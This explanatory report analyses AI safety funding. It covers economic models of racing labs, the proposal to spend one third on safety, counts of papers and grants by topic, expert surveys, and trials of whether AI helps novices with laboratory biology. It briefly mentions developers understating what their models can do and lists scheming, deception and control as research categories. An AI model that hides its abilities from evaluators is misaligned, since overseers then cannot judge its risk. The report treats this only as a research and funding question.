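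In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works out a general version in which companies choose how fast to develop AI. Each of N companies counts only 1/N of the added danger from its speed but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, two racing companies get through this period in 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The figures follow from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, so they are not forecasts.

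In Gan's model of three racing companies, when the safety share of computing rose from 5% to 25%, the companies also raised the share they spent on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. When Gan instead made safety research more productive, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Companies in the model may keep racing when they expect the winner to lose money, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, giving companies more resources can reduce risk in the model when there are few of them, because each can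 then put more into both safety and speed.

Competition can also work in favour of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI model and bear the costs when it fails. In this analysis, the businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally increases investment in safety. This incentive is a good reason to expect companies to fix errors and data leaks, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who neither buy nor sell the model.

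Companies might also slow down together without a government rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced companies both pause if their AI is slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race if it is far more capable than that. They can still end up racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Funding safety research may therefore reduce the danger of a race but not eliminate it.

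### Dividing computing inside a company

Jones weighs safety spending against consumption in general, while a frontier company weighs it against capability research and serving customers. In his model, Gan takes as given how much service customers will give up and looks for the division of computing that lowers the risk most.

The company starts by using 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers, and the chance of catastrophe is again 75%. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services, the company can raise the safety share to 14.8% throughout the dangerous period, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. If the company does most of the extra safety work early, the chance falls to 51%, because early knowledge makes every later stage safer. With a starting risk of 25%, the same early effort lowers the risk to 14%.

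Further sacrifices lower the chance by less. When customers give up 34.5% of the value of their services, the chance falls from 51% to 36%, but when they give up 69.1%, it falls only to 30%. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so nearly tripling the share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

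Gan sets the overall productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's scenario, assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This is a judgement, like Jones's assumption about a year's GDP. It affects who should give up computing, because taking it from customers becomes the better choice in more cases if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes.

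At the baseline productivity, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to fund safety work when that research uses more than 64% of a company's computing. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. If it is above 64%, Anthropic could fund more safety work at a lower cost to its customers by slowing its capability research. The model does not determine how large a sacrifice would be right, because a regulator has to decide that first.

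### From the ideal total to the next dollar

Jones's figure of $85,000 per person implies a US GDP of about $29 trillion, so 1% is $290 billion. Philanthropic funders expect to commit between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion to AI risk in 2026. Anthropic's safety research used at most about $530 million of computing in half a year, and four British programmes together cost $125 million over several years. Even if all risk research in the world cost $10 billion a year, that would be 0.03% of US GDP. The corrected optimum for a 5% risk, 8.3% of GDP, is about 240 times that amount.

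The models don't show that the next dollar would be well spent. At a 5% risk, the early dollars in Jones's model buy about $2 of safety each. If spending were only a third as effective, they would buy less than $1 and the best budget would be zero. The large gap between actual and ideal spending therefore depends on a fairly small margin in the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how a regulator could pace AI development, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

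Another problem with Jones's assumption is that it concerns what a whole year's GDP would achieve, while a funder needs to know what the next $10 million would achieve. Early research might be far more productive than Jones assumes. Suppose that $29 billion, a thousandth of a year's GDP, would halve the removable part of a 1% risk. The best budget would then be only about $25 billion a year, but each early dollar would buy about $400 worth of safety. The case for spending the next dollar can therefore be much stronger even when the best total budget is smaller.

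The value of a single grant depends on how much it changes the risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $100 million grant pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 34 million. No funder could ever observe a reduction that small, and researchers could claim it for nearly any project, including one that raises the risk by making AI systems more capable. Funders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a method finds flaws that researchers have deliberately planted in a model, or whether AI companies adopt it.

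The models also count much more than research as safety spending. Jones's model includes anything that lowers the risk, and most of what Americans gave up during the pandemic was ordinary economic activity. Slowing AI development would also mean giving up economic activity. In Gan's model of racing companies, a shared rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a far larger effect than raising the safety share to 25%. If that is even roughly right, most of an ideal safety budget would be products and growth that people go without, and grants would be a small part.

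A research budget can't usefully grow faster than the supply of people who can use it. If one researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, 1% of US GDP would pay for 290,000 researchers. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. The number has risen since, and AI systems can now do some of the work, but a sudden large increase in funding would still go largely into higher pay for the same people. Funders can pay to train more researchers, as several already do, but it takes years for a beginner to be able to lead a project. Jones's model leaves out this training time. Its published optimum rises to 16.9% of GDP a year when the danger is five years away instead of ten, even though that leaves less time to train people.

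### The one-third proposal

A company or ministry has to set a budget without knowing how effective research will be. In 2023 a group of prominent scientists published a paper calling on AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). The group included three winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others repeated the call in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024.

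IDAIS (2023), a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, asked leading developers to spend the same fraction, a third, on AI safety, without mentioning ethical use. It also asked governments to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits in at least the same proportion.

The one-third share is a rule of thumb and isn't based on an estimate of the risk or of what research can achieve. In Jones's model, the right amount of safety spending has no fixed relation to spending on AI. Still, a fixed share has a practical advantage over a fixed sum, because it grows automatically as companies spend more on making AI more capable.

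Gan's model of computing allocation gives some support to a fixed share. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work and estimated how much a regulator would raise the risk of catastrophe by choosing constant shares before knowing which version was true. In the ten versions where safety work does not also make AI more capable, the increase was at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, not knowing which version was true could raise the risk by 7 to 11 points.

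The same model allows a rough check on the proposed one third. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services, safety receives about 23% of the computing that goes to research. If they give up 34.5%, it receives about 38%. One third is between these shares and would require customers to give up about a quarter of the value of their services. The proposal is therefore within the model's range, but only because that range depends on how much sacrifice somebody has already decided to accept.

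Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026, so meeting the target of a third would take more than five times as much. A third would have come to between $1.5 billion and $3 billion for the first half of 2026, roughly what philanthropic funders expect to commit in the whole year. A third of the US National Science Foundation's AI budget would be about $233 million a year.

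The rule's main practical weakness is that companies would have a strong reason to relabel existing work, such as training on human feedback, as safety. Relabeling could bring a company much closer to a third without any new experiments, so the target would need a definition of safety work that outsiders can check. The target would also work better if it started lower and rose over several years. The number of researchers could then grow along with the funding, and the first results could show whether a third is too much or too little.

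## Which topics receive little money

A topic may have a small budget because funders have overlooked it, or because money achieves little there. To tell the difference, philanthropic funders often assess a problem's importance (how much good solving it would do), neglectedness (how few resources it already gets), and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring).

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

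Each part has a precise meaning as a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When a funder multiplies the three ratios, the middle terms cancel and leave good done ÷ extra dollars, which is the marginal value of money for that topic. A small budget strengthens the case for funding a topic because the same grant increases that budget by a larger percentage. An extra $1 million doubles a $1 million budget but adds only 1% to a $100 million budget.

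A topic that receives less money can still be the worse one to fund. In this hypothetical example, a funder has $100,000 to give to one of two lines of research.

| | Monitoring AI agents | Proving mathematically that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Present yearly budget | $50 million | $2 million |
| Harm prevented by solving 1% of the problem | $40 million | $60 million |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more money | 0.2% | 0.002% |
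| Increase in the budget from $100,000 | 0.2% | 5% |
| Harm prevented by the $100,000 | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |

Research on proofs gets a twenty-fifth as much money as monitoring and would prevent more harm if it succeeded. Monitoring is still the better choice because progress there is much easier. Proofs would become the better choice if 1% more money solved 0.006% of the problem instead of 0.002%, and hardly any funder could estimate tractability that precisely. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which estimate most affects the result than for ranking topics.

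### Whether companies would do the work anyway

A grant achieves less if somebody else would have paid for the same work. If there is a 75% chance that AI companies would soon do the monitoring research themselves, the expected benefit of the grant falls from $1.6 million to $0.4 million, and the research on proofs becomes the better choice.

Companies can change their plans quickly, as they have in interpretability research. Anthropic's team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how neural networks function. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and tracing its causes. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes reading that reasoning a weaker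 safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A funder can expect companies to do much of the work on detecting hidden misbehaviour in today's models. Companies have moved away from the long-term project of understanding a model completely, so that project now depends more on outsiders. But the move could also mean that the people who know the project best think it less promising.

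Some safety problems shrink as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and found that results on many safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety) closely followed that score. The next model will probably do better on such a benchmark even without safety research, so a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

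This is a reason to favour problems that greater capability doesn't solve or makes worse, such as a model's usefulness to people who want to build weapons. But even when benchmark scores closely track capability, greater capability may not be solving the underlying problem, because the benchmark may measure it poorly. In that case, a better benchmark would be worth funding.

### Counts of papers

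*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the conference survey described earlier, is the most recent large count and also sorts its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subtopics.

| Subtopic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain behaviour from a model's internals | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to do what people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
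| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand hostile inputs | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Help people judge work too hard for them to check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could cause great harm | 55 | 2.4% |
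| Monitoring | Watch models in use | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study interactions between AI systems | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of how agents reason and choose | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limit the damage an untrusted model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
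| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Build simple examples of misaligned AI | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | Study biological dangers from AI | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Study harm to AI systems | 2 | 0.1% |

Six subtopics account for 89% of the papers, partly because they are older. Adversarial robustness was the largest subtopic until interpretability passed it in 2023, while work on monitoring, deception and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. The eight-year total understates the current share of these newer subtopics.

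The survey covers only conference papers, so it especially undercounts policy research and evaluation, whose results often appear in reports or in documents released with a model. It includes only nine papers on control, yet Redwood Research, which did early work on control, is among Coefficient Giving's largest grantees.

The count is also a poor guide to what safety funders pay for. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the survey's list of safety groups. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose text the survey could retrieve (16%) had such a link. The survey probably missed some links, but most of the field's growth has clearly come from researchers outside those groups.

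Other counts also show safety's share rising. Silva found that it grew from 0.5% of papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and puts the 2025 share at about 12% of papers at leading AI conferences, up from 9% in 2022. Of 18,000 papers from 2025, it found only 10 on threats to thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

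*The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts fairness and explainability as safety topics and covers AI research in general instead of a few conferences. It found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's later data page, *AI safety*, shows that the yearly number of safety articles grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024. American and European grant lists probably omit the funding for most of the Chinese work.

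### Counts of grants and projects

Grants measure funding more directly than papers do. *Announcing Trace* introduces Manifund's database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, covering more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. Users can look up a funder or recipient and break the money down by cause. Where a funder publishes no figure, Manifund enters an estimate and labels it as one.

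The share of that total going to each topic can change quickly. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution for alignment research is almost 6% of all funding in the database, so one grant can make a small topic look large. Manifund's 13 funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, about two-thirds of the database's total for more than two decades. Grants for an organisation's general costs are also hard to classify, because the recipient may work on several topics.

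Of the $34.2 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for 2025, about $29.4 million (86%) went to AI, about $2.6 million (7%) to biosecurity, and about $161,000 (less than 0.5%) to other global catastrophic risks. These estimates come from sorting the 89 recipients by the work described on their websites. Some recipients work on two causes, so the AI figure could be anywhere from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. The estimates don't divide the AI money by topic.

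Training programmes can show where research is heading earlier than papers do, since many of today's trainees will write the papers of the next few years. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) groups by theme the projects and mentors publicly listed by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter.

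A count of these bets would miss shortages of staff other than researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all programmes for newcomers train researchers, even though people in the field broadly agree that research is not its most neglected career. The count would also give little weight to expensive work, because a project that needs a laboratory counts the same as one that needs only a laptop.

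Timing explains some of the disagreement between these measures. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely match and that one tends to follow the other by years. This lag could explain why control looks neglected in a count of papers but not in a list of grants.

### What experts would fund

Counts don't measure how much a topic matters or what extra money would achieve, so some researchers have asked experts. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas. Only 53 responded, between December 2024 and March 2025, and each rated only areas they knew.

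The respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

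| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for skill at cyberattacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
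| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Restricting access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The survey's question about $10 million partly covers neglectedness, which has no separate question. An expert who knows that a field is already well funded should expect less from an extra $10 million. The scores still don't measure benefit per dollar, because an average rating of 4 means stronger agreement than a 2 but not twice the benefit.

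Six of the ten areas that respondents scored highest involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, while theoretical work on how training finds its solutions scored near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may have a reason to understate what their models can do, such as meeting a regulator's standard. If so, companies are likely to do too little of the research that would uncover hidden abilities, though Anthropic has done some.

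The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 19.13, level with cyberattacks. Another 29 areas got too few ratings to score at all. Most respondents who described their expertise were computer scientists. The survey also left out policy and the study of AI's effects on society, so it can't show whether those subjects deserve more money than the ones it ranked.

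O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance. There is little direct evidence for this. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, only five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, and the money available to the whole field has since grown several-fold.

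One exercise found security engineering important but too large a job for $10 million, and a later one reached a similar result. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises a 2026 paper by the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, with input from more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective priorities were basics that the field lacks, such as shared resources and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important priorities mostly needed governments or long technical projects, such as making confidential computing (which protects data while a computer processes it) practical for wide use. A funder with $10 million and a government with $1 billion should therefore choose different projects, even if they agree about the risks.

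*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists priorities agreed at a meeting of researchers from the United States, China and other countries. O'Brien and colleagues note that it doesn't rank them. Under risk assessment alone, it includes audits, dangerous capabilities, loss of control, effects on society, and metrology, the science of measurement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a guide to research priorities by policy area. Both editions are useful for checking whether a funder has missed a topic, but not for choosing between listed topics.

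The largest recent survey covers risks rather than research. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm within five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

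On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody adds new safeguards, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. They also considered a future in which organisations and governments make what *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* calls "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts". Five risks stayed above 10% in that future: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The estimate for competition fell to 10% or less, which suggests that the experts thought practical measures would substantially reduce that risk.

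These probabilities are hard to compare because the survey put a $100 billion loss in the same class as a million deaths. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. Under the $100 billion threshold, unemployment can count as a catastrophe through lost income alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also asked about AI welfare, but their ten kinds of harm did not include harm to AI systems, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. A ranking of severity, however accurate, would cover only the importance part of the test.

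The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a survey of 111 national security experts, who raised concerns about catastrophic risks, the use of AI in nuclear systems and how unprepared policymakers are. None of the 17 subtopics in the conference count is about nuclear weapons, and funders can overlook a topic that has no category.

A few topics appear in enough of this evidence to compare.

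| Topic | Share of conference papers | Experts' scores in 2025 | Evidence about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% | 17.5 for testing and applying its methods | Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned to near-term uses |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 2.4% | 19.1 to 20.2 for tests in three areas | $25 million from Open Philanthropy for tests of agents |
| Multi-agent safety | 1.9% | 17.6 to 18.4 | One call worth up to $10 million |
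| Control | 0.4% | 17.0 | More than $70 million recommended for Redwood, which also does other work |

The evidence of underfunding is strongest for multi-agent safety. There are few papers on it, Delaney and colleagues found none from the three companies they studied, and experts ranked every part of it in the top 30 of 105 areas. A funder who judged AI control by the number of papers, without also looking at grants, would have been misled.

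### What funders say is missing

The multi-agent call that Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences joined has a budget of up to $10 million, almost exactly the sum that O'Brien and colleagues had asked experts about. The experts rated research on measuring and testing groups of agents 4.14 out of 5 for tractability with that much funding, so the call comes close to testing their judgement. If the grants produce few usable methods within two or three years, funders should put less trust in the other tractability scores too.

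Ten million dollars is only about 0.5% of what philanthropic funders expect to give for AI risk in 2026, but that doesn't prove it is too little. The conference survey found 45 papers on the subject in eight years, so few researchers may be ready to use a much larger sum. A funder could reasonably start with a call for proposals of this size and spend more if good applications exceed the budget.

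A topic may also lack money because no organisation exists to receive it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, lists some proposed ones, and refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This is consistent with Berger's view that the hard part is often finding a founder. If he is right, a bigger budget for research grants would do little for such a topic until somebody had set up an organisation to work on it.

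Funders also see gaps that a survey of technical researchers could not have found. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic are offering around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, for example by using their position in the chip supply chain or helping those two coordinate. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The total matches the total for the multi-agent call, though nobody has compared the value of the two topics.

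A funder can also steer researchers away from crowded subjects. Robustness and red-teaming make up a quarter of the conference papers, and much of that work concerns deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. In part of a 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy said it was more interested in inputs that accidentally trigger misaligned behaviour than in deliberate attacks. This preference makes sense if companies will pay to stop the attacks anyway because they are embarrassing, but it would be a mistake if attackers turned out to be the greater danger.

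### Extreme future risks and present harms

The most persistent dispute about priorities is whether to address possible catastrophes first or start with the harm that AI already does. People who would put catastrophes first argue that a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives and end every chance to fix other problems. In a 2023 interview that Silva quotes, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once humanity is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter".

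This case is stronger because research into extinction risks has to come before any disaster. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, whereas society can learn from a biased algorithm through complaints, lawsuits and repairs. The danger may also be near. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years at more than one in five.

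The first argument for funding work on present harms is that they are certain. Researchers can count the people affected, try a remedy and see whether it works, as they could with the health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Nobody can check whether a grant has changed the chance of extinction like this, so a funder who wants to know that money has done some good has a reason to fund work on present harms, even if those harms are smaller.

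Defining a catastrophe as a threat to all of humanity excludes any harm to a minority, however severe. Silva objects that racism against Black people has already been catastrophic, since it served to justify slavery and colonialism. Silva names only two AI companies whose safety frameworks cover discrimination, Nvidia and Cohere. Research methods can miss such harm too, because 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and some harm is visible only in people's lives.

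Silva also follows other critics in tracing the ideas behind the AI safety movement to eugenics. This history may help explain what the movement overlooks, but it doesn't determine whether a danger is real. Tegmark's argument also has a gap, because it compares the importance of whole problems rather than the good an extra dollar would do in each. Even if extinction matters more than everything else combined, an extra $1 million might do more good in a field with ten papers a year than in one where researchers are struggling to spend the money they have. Someone who accepts a 5% risk of extinction and thinks research can reduce it should still want most of the money to go to that research.

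Supporters of AI safety research and of AI ethics research would have less to argue about if money and attention for one did not reduce what the other gets. Silva argues that AI safety has drawn political attention away from people whom AI harms today, and found that safety papers have overtaken ethics papers. But that finding compares shares of a field that grew quickly. The three ethics conferences in Silva's data published 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.3%. Ethics research has grown more slowly than safety research, but these conferences show no sign that it has shrunk.

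In experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. This result may not apply to funding, because a ministry has to divide a limited budget between the two.

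The best evidence that funding one subject can reduce funding for another comes from governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has a limited budget and has had a narrower remit since 2025, which leaves less money for research on discrimination.

Which topics lose money when philanthropists fund AI risk research depends on what those donors would otherwise have supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to have given a larger share of its money to work on nuclear war and other global catastrophes before AI came to dominate its grants. That change probably reduced funding for research on other extreme risks more than for research on present harms.

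## Biosecurity and biosafety research

Only 3 of the 2,328 AI safety papers in the conference survey deal with biological dangers from AI. But biosecurity research has its own laboratories and funders, and philanthropic spending on it has grown almost as fast as spending on AI safety.

Biosecurity researchers study whether AI helps people cause deliberate harm, while biosafety researchers study whether AI-assisted biology leads to more or worse accidents. The two problems need different remedies. A filter that blocks questions about weapons might prevent an attack, but it wouldn't keep a student from falling ill after a chatbot gives bad advice about disinfecting a lab bench.

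### What written tests miss

AI models now score higher than most specialists on written tests of practical laboratory knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1% on a test of laboratory problems in their own areas of expertise, while the leading model scored 43.8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that every frontier model tested gave better troubleshooting advice than human experts.

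Such tests used to be good for ruling out danger, because a company could reasonably conclude that a model that knew less than a biologist would not turn a novice into one. That reasoning fails once models beat the experts, as METR (2026) points out in an account of a laboratory trial that one of its researchers helped to run. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Whoever writes a test question has already picked out the relevant facts and used the right terms. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know what to mention, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice.

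Studies that give people an AI model and a task on a screen come closer to real use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

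The UK institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set of laboratory instructions. The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have. This is still a large effect, and it was reasonable to expect some of it to carry over to the laboratory.

### The trial with 153 novices

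*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of that expectation. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

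The AI group could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no instruction in biology. Participants were told what to achieve but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

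Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this was one of many comparisons, and at least one could easily be significant by chance. The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

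Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had fixed in advance.

### How much the null result shows

With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 600 participants, about four times as many as the trial had. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of the time didn't have a huge effect, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

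The trial also differed from a real attack, which could be harder in some ways and easier in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But an attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks and learn to get more out of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

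Most importantly, the models date from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations to see where the DNA task had gone wrong. They found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the correct materials, but many of them had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. Poor technique at the bench therefore seems less likely to be the main problem than the original analysis suggested.

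The models had often given bad advice at a step that needs no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may somewhat overstate the novices' ability, since people who got the planning right were probably more careful at the bench too. But if bad advice caused much of the problem, a repeat with current models could produce quite different results.

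In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which experts had expected to be hard. But hardly anyone in either group finished the whole sequence, which lends some support to their critics.

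### Why there are so few laboratory trials

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Its participants spent over 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't wait for a study like this.

METR thinks the shortage of people who can recruit and supervise 150 beginners in a working laboratory is a bigger obstacle than money. It puts the cost of one leading written biology test at $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million, and such tests tend to become too easy for new models within months. METR suggests running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies use before each release are still informative. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

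This schedule assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial has worrying results. A company can do this for a model that runs on its own computers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the trial of an open-weight model would have to come before its release.

Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts are expensive to recruit and success is hard to define in research that nobody has done before. Yet a trained biologist needs much less help than a novice to become dangerous. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of AI separately for different kinds of user, because a small gain for a well-equipped group may matter more than a large one for somebody working alone.

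Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of 2026 models by early December 2026. The UK institute mentions internal studies in which novices using AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more did better. It has not published these studies in detail, and Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of this kind, including two earlier laboratory trials, both tiny.

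| Study | Participants | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | On screen | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing instructions | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
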